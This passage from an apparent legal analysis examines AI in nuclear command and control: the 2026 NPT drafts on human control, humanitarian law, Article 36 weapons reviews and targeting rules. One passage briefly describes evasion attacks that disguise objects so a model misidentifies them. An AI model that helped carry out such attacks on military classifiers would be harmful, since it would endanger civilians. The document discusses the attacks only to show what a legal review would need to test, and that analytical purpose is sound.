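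A clear consensus could still have closed several of the treaty's gaps. The parties could have agreed that the "effective measures" they must negotiate include limits on AI in NC3, or that a vendor's ability to cause a launch is "control" under Article I. The American answers of 1967 on nuclear sharing lacked this kind of general agreement, and the parties were no closer to it in 2026. Viet's first draft expressed concern about possible new sharing arrangements. By 18 May his paragraph on sharing only noted that discussion was continuing and encouraged more dialogue, and Italy still asked him to delete it. The Italian delegate said these arrangements involve no transfer of weapons and that the text left out their contribution to non-proliferation.

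A review conference cannot rewrite the treaty by interpreting it. Article VI is a promise to negotiate, so reading it to require human approval of every launch would add a new obligation. That would take an amendment under Article VIII, which needs approval from a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon States and every party on the IAEA's Board of Governors at the time. The amendment would then bind only the states that ratified it. Neither an agreed interpretation nor an amendment would bind India, Israel or Pakistan, and an agreed interpretation would not give inspectors access to NC3.

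Delegates argued over this boundary on 18 May in connection with peaceful nuclear energy. Russia objected that adding to the treaty's words "would be an interpretation of obligations" and would perhaps require revising the treaty. The Dutch delegate replied that if the parties could only repeat the treaty, they would have finished in the first week. The Vienna Convention supports the Dutch position because it provides for parties to interpret the treaties they have signed. But any party that objects to an interpretation can block consensus on it.

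### The AI wording in successive drafts

Viet circulated his first text, "Draft Zero", on 6 May, in the second week of the four-week conference. According to the UN's press release from the last day, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the draft referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons and to measures against risks from emerging technologies, such as interference with command and control.

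Several states wanted stronger language on AI in NC3. Viet added a reference to "emerging technologies, in particular artificial intelligence" in the next draft, Rev. 1 of 13 May. The paragraph was in the draft's part on Article VI, although the risk it described went beyond arms racing.

*NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026), posted by an anonymous user, appears to be a fuller comparison of these two texts. It is unverified, but it matches the phrases that the UN and the Arms Control Association quote. If it is accurate, Draft Zero called for human control "over nuclear weapons at all times", and Rev. 1 changed this to human control and involvement "over decisions to employ nuclear weapons". The second version is weaker because officers who switch on an automatic retaliation system could claim that they had decided to employ the weapons, but could much less easily claim that they still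 controlled them. Neither version would clearly cover the false warning, because a person still makes the decision.

Rev. 2 followed on 17 May and called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" and for steps to reduce the risks of AI, according to *One Day To Go*, Elbahtimy's (2026) commentary on the drafts. The next day, Viet invited comments on it paragraph by paragraph. Progress was so slow that on 19 May he moved the talks into closed sessions, without broadcasts or outside observers, according to Elbahtimy's *The Clock Ticks Down* (2026).

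Rev. 3, issued on 21 May, no longer included the wording on human control. Viet had cut the operative paragraphs from 93 to 45, and the closest remaining reference was to "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies", in a list of topics for reducing nuclear risk. He also weakened the surrounding text. Under Rev. 2 the nuclear-weapon States were to agree on measures to prevent nuclear war, such as keeping forces at the lowest feasible level of alert, but under Rev. 3 they would "explore voluntary measures".

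Rev. 4, the last version, kept the phrase about emerging technologies but did not restore the reference to human control. On 22 May, Viet announced that there was no consensus and did not put the text to the conference for adoption. This was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed outcome.

Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) identifies the Iran conflict as the main cause of the failure. The dispute over AI did not cause it. The United States insisted on wording that faulted Iran, and the final draft included a sentence that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that Iran rejected this sentence and also objected to the removal of an earlier passage on the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The American delegate said afterwards that his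 country had been ready to join a consensus on Rev. 4, which by then would not have committed the United States to anything on human control.

### Who objected to the AI wording

Rauf writes that Russia "alone" had opposed the language on AI in nuclear command and control, and that it insisted on wording "so hedged as to be meaningless". He followed the conference closely and circulated his own comparison of the last two drafts to diplomats, but he neither quotes a Russian statement on the AI language nor gives a reason for the objection. His chronology is also imprecise, since he lists the AI language among the losses in the final version, although the passage on human control was already missing from Rev. 3.

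Other accounts do not confirm the claim. The UN's closing press release reports the deletion but not who asked for it. Flatoff and Kimball attribute two other late deletions to apparent Russian objections, but those concerned North Korea and the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. Elbahtimy writes that the change would ease objections from "states reluctant to commit to binding constraints on military AI" but does not name them.

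Resistance may have been wider. Flatoff and Kimball report that all five nuclear-weapon States worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, though they do not mention AI among these. Britain, France and the United States had endorsed human control on 1 May, so they are less likely to have opposed the principle. They might still have preferred a national pledge, which they could reword themselves, to a paragraph that other parties could hold against them.

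Russian opposition is therefore plausible, but Rauf is the only source for the claim that Russia was alone. The reasons for the objection are unknown. Viet made the cut during closed talks, so a reliable answer would probably have to come from delegations' written proposals or from people who attended.

### What adoption would have changed

Rev. 2 was the stronger text on AI, but it would still have been a weak source of law if the parties had adopted it. In that draft, the conference "called for" human control, which is the language of a political appeal. Because the paragraph came under Article VI, a state could have argued more easily that AI in NC3 belongs in the negotiations that article requires. But the placement would not have shown that the parties thought Article VI already obliged them to keep a human in control. The text might also have served as evidence of a customary rule.

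In Rev. 3, Viet replaced the declaratory style with a statement that the parties "decide to" take the actions listed. Elbahtimy sees this as an attempt to give the document firmer procedural standing. The new wording would have made little difference on AI, because the measures states decided to explore would still be voluntary, and their discussion of the benefits and risks of new technology could still end without any result.

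Another part of the late drafts might have had more practical effect on NC3. Under Rev. 3, the next review conference would have held a session on each nuclear-weapon State's national report, and the UN's disarmament office would have collected questions in advance. Other governments could have asked which parts of the command chain use machine learning, who supplies the models and what "human control" means in practice. The drafts gave nobody a right to check the answers, and Rauf says the final version made the open sessions private. On the last day the United States proposed adopting the section on the review process separately. Russia and China spoke against this, and Viet found no consensus for it.

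Since the conference adopted none of the drafts, none of them is a subsequent agreement, and the NPT's meaning has not changed. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed that the parties' existing legal obligations remain. By the same reasoning, a nuclear-weapon State cannot treat the removal of the human-control wording as proof that the parties rejected human control. They may have dropped it for many reasons, including the hope of saving the rest of the document. Preparatory meetings for the next review conference begin in 2028, and the conference will take place in 2031.

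## Whether the law of war binds nuclear weapons at all

The NPT has no rules on how a state may use nuclear weapons in a war. Any such rules belong to IHL, so IHL can restrain an AI system in NC3 only if it applies to nuclear weapons themselves. The nuclear-armed states that have addressed this accept that it does. They and their critics disagree about which parts of IHL apply and whether any nuclear strike could comply.

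### The Conventions of 1949 and common Article 1

Yordanova, in *Artificial Intelligence and Armed Conflicts*, traces the four Geneva Conventions to Henry Dunant's campaign to help the wounded after the battle of Solferino in 1859. A separate tradition, named after the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, dealt with weapons and the conduct of fighting. The drafters of 1949 worked mainly in the Geneva tradition, so they wrote chiefly about people who were wounded, captured or living under occupation.

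The fourth Geneva Convention, on civilians, does little to restrict nuclear targeting. Most of its rules cover "protected persons", meaning people in the hands of a state of which they are not nationals. This excludes the inhabitants of an enemy city that the attacker does not control. A few provisions do restrict attacks. For example, a state may never attack a civilian hospital that is serving as one, so striking such a hospital on an AI system's recommendation would breach the Convention. But the Conventions have no general rule on choosing targets, or on weighing civilian deaths against military gain.

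Under common Article 1, which is the same in all four Conventions, the parties undertake "to respect and to ensure respect for the present Convention in all circumstances". To respect the Convention, a state must keep its own officials and forces within the rules. Ensuring respect also requires it to act beforehand, through training, orders and supervision. A government could not excuse a breach by saying that its officers had followed a program's advice.

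The words "the present Convention" limit the article to the rules of 1949, which barely cover targeting. States also disagree on whether they must ensure that other states respect the Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes humanitarian law, says they must, while the United States denies any such general duty.

The Geneva Conventions have no nuclear exception. The London Nuclear Warfare Tribunal, a panel convened by campaigners, observed that the American and British governments did not ask for one in 1949, although the bomb already existed. Both governments took a different approach to the Protocol of 1977.

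### Additional Protocol I and the nuclear declarations

The general rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I and in customary law. The conference that drafted the Protocol between 1974 and 1977 did not substantively debate nuclear weapons, and the text neither mentions nor excludes them. Some states therefore added declarations about nuclear weapons when they signed or joined.

Britain declared that "the rules introduced by the Protocol apply exclusively to conventional weapons", leaving other rules of international law untouched (reproduced in the UK government's *The Geneva Conventions Act (First Protocol) Order 1998*, 1998). France understands the Protocol as "exclusively concerning conventional weapons, and as neither regulating nor prohibiting nuclear weapons" (Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*).

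The American, British and French positions in the table below come mainly from *Published National Doctrines of Nuclear Weapon States*, a chapter that collects military manuals and official statements. The Russian position comes from a 1995 statement to the International Court of Justice.

| State | Additional Protocol I | Nuclear declaration | Stated position on IHL and nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
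| United States | Signed, not a party | Yes, on signing | The law of war governs nuclear weapons as it does conventional ones |
| Russia | Party | No | Limits on methods and means of war "definitely also extend to nuclear weapons" |
| United Kingdom | Party | Yes | General principles apply; rules new in the Protocol do not |
| France | Party | Yes | No specific ban, but the law of armed conflict applies |
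| China | Party | No | No detailed public statement |
| India | Not signed | Not applicable | Argued in 1995, before its 1998 weapons tests, that nuclear use is unlawful |
| Pakistan | Signed, not a party | No | No detailed public statement |
| Israel | Not signed | Not applicable | None, as it does not confirm having the weapons |
| North Korea | Party | No | No detailed statement since it acquired the weapons |

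The British wording depends on a distinction between rules that the Protocol created and existing rules that it only wrote down. States already had a customary duty not to attack civilians, so the Protocol did not "introduce" that rule and the declaration does not affect it. The British military manual accordingly subjects nuclear weapons to "the same general principles as apply to other weapons". France's declaration is broader because it covers all the Protocol's provisions, but it can only remove France's duties under the Protocol. France still has the customary duty not to attack civilians, and the French manual accepts that the law of armed conflict limits nuclear use.

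There is no agreed list of the new rules. The clearest example of a new rule is the ban on methods of warfare expected to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage" to the natural environment. *The United Kingdom's practice on the protection of the environment*, by CEOBS, a British charity that studies war and the environment, finds that the UK government considers nuclear weapons exempt from the main environmental rules. The status of other parts of the Protocol is also disputed. The Italian jurist Pocar notes that some states outside it, including major powers, have serious reservations about whether one or more of its principles bind them.

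It is harder to tell whether a rule binds nuclear weapons if it was new in 1977 but has since become customary law. Britain might say that it has persistently objected to applying such a rule to nuclear weapons, since it declared its position when it signed the Protocol, when it ratified it in 1998 and when it extended it to overseas territories in 2002. No court has ruled on that argument. It could matter a great deal for AI, because the age and customary status of the Protocol's most detailed duties, such as some of its precautions and its weapons review, are the easiest to dispute.

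There is also a dispute over whether such a declaration is a reservation or an interpretative declaration. A reservation changes a state's obligations under a treaty, while an interpretative declaration only gives the state's view of what the treaty means. Baroness Young told the House of Lords in June 1986 that Britain needed no nuclear reservation because the Protocol had no provisions on nuclear weapons (Hansard, 1986). Disarmament lawyers argue that what a state calls its declaration is irrelevant. LCNP's *The French “Interpretative Declaration” Regarding Nuclear Weapons* makes that case about a similar French statement on the International Criminal Court's treaty, which forbids reservations.

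The argument is weaker against the declarations to the Protocol, because the Protocol does not ban reservations. Reclassifying Britain's declaration as a reservation might strengthen the declaration, since a valid reservation alters the treaty between the states concerned, whereas an interpretation is only one party's opinion. Either way, the declaration does not change customary law.

Russia, China and North Korea joined the Protocol without making a declaration about nuclear weapons; China's only reservation concerns extradition. On a plain reading, all the Protocol's rules apply to their nuclear weapons. They could reply that the negotiators as a whole meant to leave nuclear weapons aside. France relies on the same history when it cites the ICRC's original draft. The evidence for such a shared understanding is better than it was for NATO's nuclear sharing, because the American and British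 statements were on record when states signed. Even Ireland, which declared in 1999 that nuclear weapons remain subject to international law, allowed that the Protocol might not directly govern them. But an understanding that the conference neither debated nor wrote down is a weak basis for reading an exception into a general text. It is therefore unclear how far the Protocol covers these three arsenals.

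### The advisory opinion of 1996

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. Lawyers on both sides of the debate start from the Court's answer, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996).

The Court first looked for a specific ban and found none in the treaties against poison and gas, because states had never treated those treaties as covering nuclear weapons. It found none in customary law either. Some governments argued that the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 showed a belief that the law forbade them. Others replied that they had always reserved the right to use the weapons and had not needed to. Because states were divided, the judges could not find the *opinio juris* that a customary rule requires. They concluded by eleven votes to three that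 there was no comprehensive and universal prohibition.

The Court then asked whether general humanitarian law applied to nuclear weapons. In the judges' view, that law covers every weapon, including any not yet invented. They did not exempt nuclear weapons on the grounds that most of its principles are older, or that the conferences of 1949 and 1974–77 had left the weapons aside. Russia, Britain and the United States had all told the Court that the law of armed conflict covered nuclear use. The judges agreed unanimously that any use of nuclear weapons should be compatible with humanitarian law.

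The Court held, by seven votes to seven with President Bedjaoui's casting vote, that nuclear use would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict. In the same paragraph, it said it could not conclude definitively whether use would be lawful "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence", with a state's survival at stake.

The tied vote is misleading because three of the seven judges who voted against the paragraph thought it too weak. One of them, Judge Shahabuddeen, agreed that nuclear use would be contrary to humanitarian law but objected to the word "generally" (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen*, 1996). Counting those three, ten of the fourteen judges thought nuclear use would be unlawful at least in general.

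The Court's opinion gives good reason not to read its passage on self-defence as permission for a government to set humanitarian law aside when the state's survival is at stake. Earlier in the opinion, the Court said that force which is proportionate as self-defence must also comply with humanitarian law. PNND's *New developments since the ICJ AO* quotes Judge Guillaume's observation that the states before the Court had all treated the law of self-defence and humanitarian law as independent. If a threat to survival suspended the law of war, a government facing defeat could also claim a right to kill its prisoners.

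The European Leadership Network's *Thirty years later, the ICJ's advisory opinion on nuclear weapons still matters* offers a better reading, in which the judges could not agree that complying with humanitarian law was impossible in every conceivable case. Humanitarian law would then apply even when a state is defending its survival, and the open question is whether a nuclear strike could satisfy it. A leader whose AI system reports an attack that would destroy the country would still be bound by that law.

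### What the Martens clause adds

The Court also relied on the Martens clause, which first appeared in the preamble to a Hague Convention of 1899 and is named after a Russian delegate, Friedrich Martens. Under the modern version, in Article 1 of Additional Protocol I, civilians and combatants in cases that no treaty covers remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The judges treated the clause as customary law and called it an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology.

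Read narrowly, the clause prevents a government from arguing that it may use a technology as it likes because no treaty mentions it. None of the treaties discussed here has a rule on AI models that rank nuclear targets, but a commander who acts on such a ranking is still bound by the customary rules on attacks. Yordanova takes a similar approach to military AI in general. New treaties tend to come some years after new weapons, and in the meantime she would have lawyers interpret existing law in light of its established principles.

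On a broader reading of the Martens Clause, humanity and public conscience are legal standards in themselves and could forbid a practice that no other rule covers. An opponent of automatic retaliation might argue that public conscience rejects letting a machine decide to kill millions of people. Britain opposed this reading in 1995, arguing that any prohibition must be found elsewhere in customary law. The International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion does not settle the point, because the Court used the clause to confirm that existing principles apply to nuclear weapons and derived no new ban from it. The requirements of public conscience are also hard to establish, because no rule sets how much weight to give possible evidence such as opinion surveys, UN resolutions and government pledges. The narrow reading is therefore safer. It keeps existing duties in force when the technology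 changes, but does not by itself require a human to approve a launch.

### Whether any nuclear strike could comply

The ICRC accepts that IHL applies to nuclear weapons. In a working paper for the NPT review conference, ICRC (2026) repeated its view that it is "extremely doubtful" that these weapons could ever be used lawfully, and asked the nuclear-weapon States to assess whether their doctrines are compatible with IHL. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* applies this doubt even to strikes far from any town, because radiation would cause severe suffering to soldiers and might spread to populated areas.

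*International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion*, by the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, says the Court ruled nuclear weapons "generally illegal". This overstates the result, because the Court's finding concerned threat and use, not the weapons themselves, and the same opinion found no universal prohibition.

The United States, Britain and France hold that legality depends on the facts of each attack. The British manual rejects the argument that nuclear attacks are "necessarily indiscriminate", though it concedes that the threshold for lawful use is "clearly a high one". The American *Law of War Manual* calls nuclear weapons lawful for the United States but requires commanders to direct them at military objectives and forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The manual is authoritative for Pentagon personnel but does not necessarily represent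 the views of the whole American government. The French manual says openly that the ban on indiscriminate weapons and unnecessary suffering clearly poses a problem for nuclear deterrence.

American practice suggests that the manual has some effect on planning. Guidance issued in 2013 requires all nuclear plans to be consistent with the law of armed conflict. The Nautilus Institute's *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict* lists papers that the command released under freedom of information law, including one on providing legal support to its operations centre. These documents show that lawyers have a role in the process, but not that any particular plan is lawful.

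The ICRC's position is hardest to defend in the case of a single low-yield weapon used against warships far out at sea. The blast might kill few civilians, so it is difficult to argue that such a strike must be indiscriminate. But in 1996 the International Court of Justice noted that none of the governments defending limited use had described the precise circumstances that would justify it, or shown that it would not escalate into a much larger exchange. The ICRC has a much stronger case on attacks against targets in or near cities, while the law on an isolated strike remains unsettled.

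AI matters to this dispute because, under the nuclear-armed states' defence, the legality of a strike depends on information about it. Better data could not make a strike lawful if all nuclear strikes were unlawful, but if some are lawful, officers have to know what is at the target, who lives nearby and how far the fallout might travel. A model may supply all those estimates, so a government that says it judges each strike on its facts has a strong legal reason to care whether they are accurate.

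### Which duties bind which state

The Conventions of 1949 and customary law bind all nine nuclear-armed states. These states may not direct a nuclear weapon at civilians, use one where the expected civilian harm is excessive, or inflict unnecessary suffering on soldiers, and the novelty of AI does not exempt them. These are the main IHL duties governing nuclear use by the United States, India, Pakistan and Israel, which are outside the Protocol. The United States already accepts the most important of these duties in its manual, so parties and non-parties differ less than they appear to in the table.

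Britain and France are in much the same position when they plan a nuclear strike, but the whole Protocol applies to their conventional attacks, which could complicate the use of shared software. Their declarations concern nuclear weapons and do not mention the systems that support them. If a British model ranked targets for both cruise missiles and nuclear weapons, the Protocol's newer rules would govern the resulting cruise missile attacks but, in Britain's view, not the nuclear ones. The engineers might find it simpler to build the model to the stricter standard.

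Russia, China and North Korea have the widest duties on paper because they accepted the Protocol without a nuclear declaration. But they publish little about their command systems, and no inspector can check whether they comply. Settling the ambiguity over the Protocol's scope would not close this enforcement gap.

Most of IHL applies only in armed conflict. Yordanova uses the definition from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, under which a conflict between states exists "whenever there is a resort to armed force between States". A nuclear launch meets that definition, so IHL governs the strike even if it is the first act of the war and the leader ordered it because of a false warning. The officials who built and tested the warning model in peacetime were subject to fewer rules, mainly common Article 1 and any duty to review new weapons.

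A state that relies on an outside supplier keeps all its own duties under IHL, whatever its contract says. An allied government that built the model may have duties too. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state must not encourage others to violate the humanitarian rules of the Geneva Conventions, partly because of its duty to ensure respect for them. Under that standard, an ally would struggle to justify knowingly supplying a model for planning attacks on hospitals. Whether the ally must also press its partner to test the model, or stop updating it after signs of misuse, depends on the disputed wider reading of common Article 1. That article does not directly bind private vendors, which are not parties to the Conventions, so any duty to supervise them falls on governments.

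## Whether AI in the command chain must pass a legal weapons review

Most of IHL applies only once fighting has begun, but governments build and buy command software years earlier. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies during that earlier period. It requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". During the drafting of the Protocol, some states proposed an international body to assess new weapons. The proposal won little support, and the drafters left each government to review its own weapons, as Goussac and Liivoja recount in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025).

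The reviewer must apply every rule of international law that binds the state, but only to the weapon's normal or expected use. The state does not have to foresee every possible misuse, but it must still consider false warnings, because officers who act on a model's mistaken report are using the model as its designers intended.

### The terms of Article 36

The Protocol does not define "weapon", "means" or "method". *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) sets out their usual meanings. A weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, which the Protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". States generally count weapon systems as weapons too, including any sensor or program integral to the system. A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability"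 of a force. A method is the general way in which armed forces use weapons, such as high-altitude bombing.

*A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006), written for the ICRC, applies "new" to anything a state acquires for the first time, even if it is not a recent invention, and to existing weapons if a modification alters their function. Buchan gives the example of software that defends a state's own networks until its owner modifies it to pursue attackers into their networks. By the same reasoning, a warning model that officers had used for years would need a review if engineers connected it to the launch controls.

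### Four parts of the command chain

The case for a legal weapons review is clearest for an automatic launch system. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon system because one uninterrupted chain runs from identifying a rocket to firing at it. Automatic retaliation has a similar chain, from detecting nuclear detonations to launching missiles, so a reviewer would have to examine the sensors and software together with the missiles. Launching without a further human order is also arguably a new method of warfare, even if the missiles are old.

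A strike-planning tool is probably a means of warfare. Buchan argues that Lavender and Gospel, which Israel has used in Gaza to suggest people and buildings as targets, are means of warfare because they inform the choice of targets, even though human officers make the final decision. A tool that ranks nuclear strikes has much the same function. British practice supports this view: the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) lists "software used for processing target data" among the items that require review.

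It is less clear whether a state must review a warning classifier, which is software that detects missile attacks from sensor readings. Commentators whom Buchan cites would review surveillance systems that process information used in targeting, but not navigation or mapping software. A government could argue that warning software is also outside the targeting process, because it helps a leader decide whether to strike, not what to hit. The case for review is stronger for a state prepared to launch on warning than for one that would wait for a detonation, because the classifier's report may set off the launch. A retaliatory strike is still an "attack" under the Protocol.

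It is unclear from the British examples whether a communications router, which picks a path for orders through a damaged network, needs a review. Data links do, but a new tactical radio may not. A router that only finds a working path is more like the radio. One that also checks whether a launch order is authentic is much closer to being part of the weapon system, because it could cause or prevent a launch. When British military lawyers decide that equipment needs no review, they record the decision in a "non-review" and still consider whether the equipment changes a connected system enough to require a review of that system. A router might therefore need no review itself but lead to a new review of the missiles it serves.

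The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) gives the most direct guidance on decision-support software. It says states must review such software if it forms part of a weapon system or of the process in which they expect to use one. That wording covers the planning tool, and probably the classifier where forces plan to launch on warning. For other AI tools that support decisions to use force, the ICRC recommends a review, at least as a matter of good practice. It also holds that decision-support tools must never enter nuclear command and control. This guidance does not bind states, and the ICRC presents the nuclear exclusion as a recommended restriction on use, not as a consequence of Article 36.

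Fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons, according to a 2019 estimate cited by Buchan. In 2006 Lawand and colleagues listed the United States among the states with known procedures and reported that Britain and France also conducted reviews under unpublished instructions, but they did not list Russia or China.

### States outside the Protocol

The United States, India, Pakistan and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, so Article 36 binds them only if it is also customary law. The argument that it is customary rests partly on treaties. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 anticipated the assessment of future weapons. More than 170 states have since accepted Article 36, and international courts sometimes treat such wide participation as evidence of custom. Lawand and colleagues add that, logically, a state that may not use unlawful weapons has to find out whether its new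 ones are lawful.

The evidence from practice is weaker. If most parties do not carry out the reviews that the treaty already requires, their membership is poor evidence of a general practice. Because so many states are parties, the conduct of non-parties also matters more, and Buchan reports that the United States and Israel are the only non-parties known to review weapons. The United States has said that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel calls reviews the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but does not call them a legal duty. The argument from logic shows that a government must make some check before using a weapon, but not that the check must begin when the government first studies the weapon.

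The ICRC also derives a duty of review from common Article 1, the duty to respect and ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions. Buchan agrees, but thinks this duty requires a review only before a weapon enters service, and only for compliance with IHL. Because the article covers only the Conventions, the argument depends on a broader customary duty to respect all of IHL, which Buchan accepts exists. On this view, the United States would have to review an automatic launch system before switching it on, but could study and develop it without a review. This position is more persuasive than the claim that Article 36 as a whole has become custom.

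### What American policy requires

The Pentagon requires legal reviews as a matter of policy, whatever the status of Article 36. It issued its first instruction on them in 1974, three years before the Protocol. The policy covers the acquisition of "weapons or weapon systems", but not means and methods of warfare in general.

The definition of a weapon system narrows the policy further. A US Army regulation of 1979 limits the term to components with a "direct injuring or damaging effect" on people or property. A Pentagon working group later proposed a definition that mentions emerging technologies with significant legal implications but keeps the same limit. The Air Force and the Navy, which operate the nuclear forces, have their own instructions. If these use a similar definition, warning classifiers, planning tools and routers need no review. The software in an automatic launch system is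 better treated as part of the weapon, because it takes over the decision to fire, but an official could argue that even this system is exempt because only the missile does the damage.

In *The Unchecked Machine*, Zacher claims that the United States is integrating AI into its nuclear systems without legal review, but he names no nuclear system that the Pentagon fielded without one. He is a lawyer who wants Congress to make funding conditional on compliance with the law of war. He blames President Trump for withdrawing President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but the Pentagon's review requirement is decades older than that order and does not depend on it.

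Zacher complains more broadly that the administration removed important limits on AI, but the Arms Control Association reports that in May 2026 the administration reaffirmed Congress's policy requiring positive human actions to execute a nuclear order. That policy concerns how a launch happens and does not require a lawyer to examine the software. It is also uncertain how far AI has been integrated into nuclear operations. In early 2025 the European Leadership Network (2025) described the five nuclear-weapon States as still "considering" it.

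Zacher's claim remains unproven, but these documents do not disprove it, because reviews are usually classified and the American definitions may exempt most of the software he has in mind. The claim could be true without any official having broken Pentagon policy. He makes a stronger point when he warns that contractors' tools for surveillance and conventional command blur the boundary with nuclear operations. Such a tool could reach nuclear planners without anyone having classed it as a weapon.

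### The British and French declarations

Britain's nuclear declaration covers only rules that the Protocol "introduced", so it applies to Article 36 only if that article was new law in 1977. According to *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017), Article 36 "is not new law" and codifies a customary duty to implement international rules in good faith. If so, the declaration does not affect Britain's duty under Article 36.

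A general duty of good faith may require some check before a weapon enters service, but it does not include Article 36's detailed obligation to review a weapon from the moment a state begins studying it. That obligation seems to be new, and Britain can reasonably argue that its declaration excludes the obligation for nuclear weapons. France can make the same argument more simply, because its declaration covers the whole Protocol. Both governments remain bound by any duty of review under customary law.

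A government could argue that a tool used only to plan nuclear strikes shares the weapons' exemption, but Britain and France would still have to review any tool that also plans conventional strikes. The UK Ministry of Defence's account of its review procedure does not mention nuclear weapons, so it is unclear whether British reviewers examine nuclear command systems. Russia, China and North Korea have no declaration to support such an argument.

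### What a review would have to test

Reviewers have long experience with weapons whose behaviour engineers can measure on a firing range. A learning system is harder to assess because it may behave differently on inputs unlike those in its training data, and an enemy may create such inputs deliberately. Buchan describes "evasion attacks", in which someone changes an object's appearance so that a model misidentifies it, such as making a school bus look like a military vehicle. A reviewer would therefore need to see how a warning classifier handles decoys, damaged sensors and rare natural events, as well as familiar data. Buchan warns that if nobody can explain why a model succeeds, its compliance with the law may be "more luck than judgement".

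Greater reliance on AI may increase both false positives and false negatives, according to SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025). The reviewer has to assess both together, because setting a classifier to raise fewer false alarms usually makes it more likely to miss a real attack.

No one can test such a model in a real nuclear attack. Suppose a classifier judges 1,000 ambiguous events a year and its owner will tolerate one false alarm in a century. The classifier's false-alarm rate must then be below one in 100,000. To show that with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need about 300,000 independent trials without a false alarm. A computer could simulate that many, but the result would hold only if the simulated events resembled real ones. The ICRC recommends that developers record when they have tested a system only in simulation and tell its users.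 It also wants tests to cover the users themselves, including their tendency to defer to the system.

Updates may also change a model after it has passed its review. British lawyers review equipment when the ministry first funds its development, commits to buying it and brings it into service, and again if its use or capability changes. Writing for the Lieber Institute, Goussac and Liivoja note that buying AI can be more like buying a service, in which the supplier repeatedly changes the product. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their lives. Buchan thinks Article 36 requires a new review only after a material change. His reading better fits the article's word "new", but someone has to test each update to find out whether the change is material.

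A state that buys from an outside supplier must still conduct its own review, and Lawand and colleagues say it cannot simply rely on the opinion of the vendor or of another government. But the supplier may hold most of the performance data, and Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and proprietary claims can stop states from obtaining it. If officers cannot inspect the model or learn what an update changed, the reviewer has no sound basis for approving the model.

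Reviewers can also approve a system with conditions. Buchan suggests limiting an unpredictable system to stable environments or requiring direct human control whenever it is in use. A reviewer might approve a warning classifier on condition that officers never treat its report as sufficient evidence of an attack. An automatic retaliation system could not meet a condition of direct human control, because it is meant to work when the leaders are dead or unreachable. If no other condition made the system lawful, the reviewer would have to reject it.

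### Secret reviews without a common standard

Critics object that these reviews are secret and national, and that states follow no common standard. Article 36 prescribes no procedure, so a state may assign the review to a committee or a single official. Governments usually classify the results, which Buchan finds raises doubts about whether some states conduct reviews rigorously, or at all. Goussac and Liivoja point out that states have no agreed regime for verifying one another's military AI. A government determined to field a warning model could choose a reviewer likely to approve it, and its rivals would probably never know.

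Defenders of Article 36 reviews reply that the duty applies before deployment, when officials can still change or abandon a design. In Britain, the reviewing lawyers work outside the individual services' chains of command, and two of them must sign each review. Goussac and Liivoja argue that a finding that the expected use is unlawful should override any advice in favour of using the system. Review before deployment is especially valuable for nuclear command, since a leader with minutes to respond to a warning cannot investigate how the model was trained.

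The reply is convincing for a government that wants to comply, but it does not help other states find out whether a government has complied. In 2015 Britain invited other governments to compare their weapons review procedures, and 14 states took part. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol says that parties can ask one another about their internal procedures. But Article 36 gives them no right to see the review of a particular system.

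## Distinction, proportionality and precautions when AI proposes the targets

A weapons review determines whether a state may use a system. Each strike that officers plan with the system must also satisfy the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. A tool that ranks nuclear strikes by expected civilian deaths is relevant to all three rules, because they depend on facts about the target and the people who live near it.

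### The content of the rules

Article 48 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A railway bridge may meet both conditions while troops are crossing it and neither a week later, so an old entry in a target database is weak evidence that the bridge is still a military objective.

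Under the Protocol, an attacker who is in doubt must presume that a person is a civilian and that a school or house is not being used for military action. The Protocol does not specify how much doubt triggers these presumptions. If a model rates a school 70 per cent likely to contain a command post, an officer still has to decide whether the remaining 30 per cent is enough.

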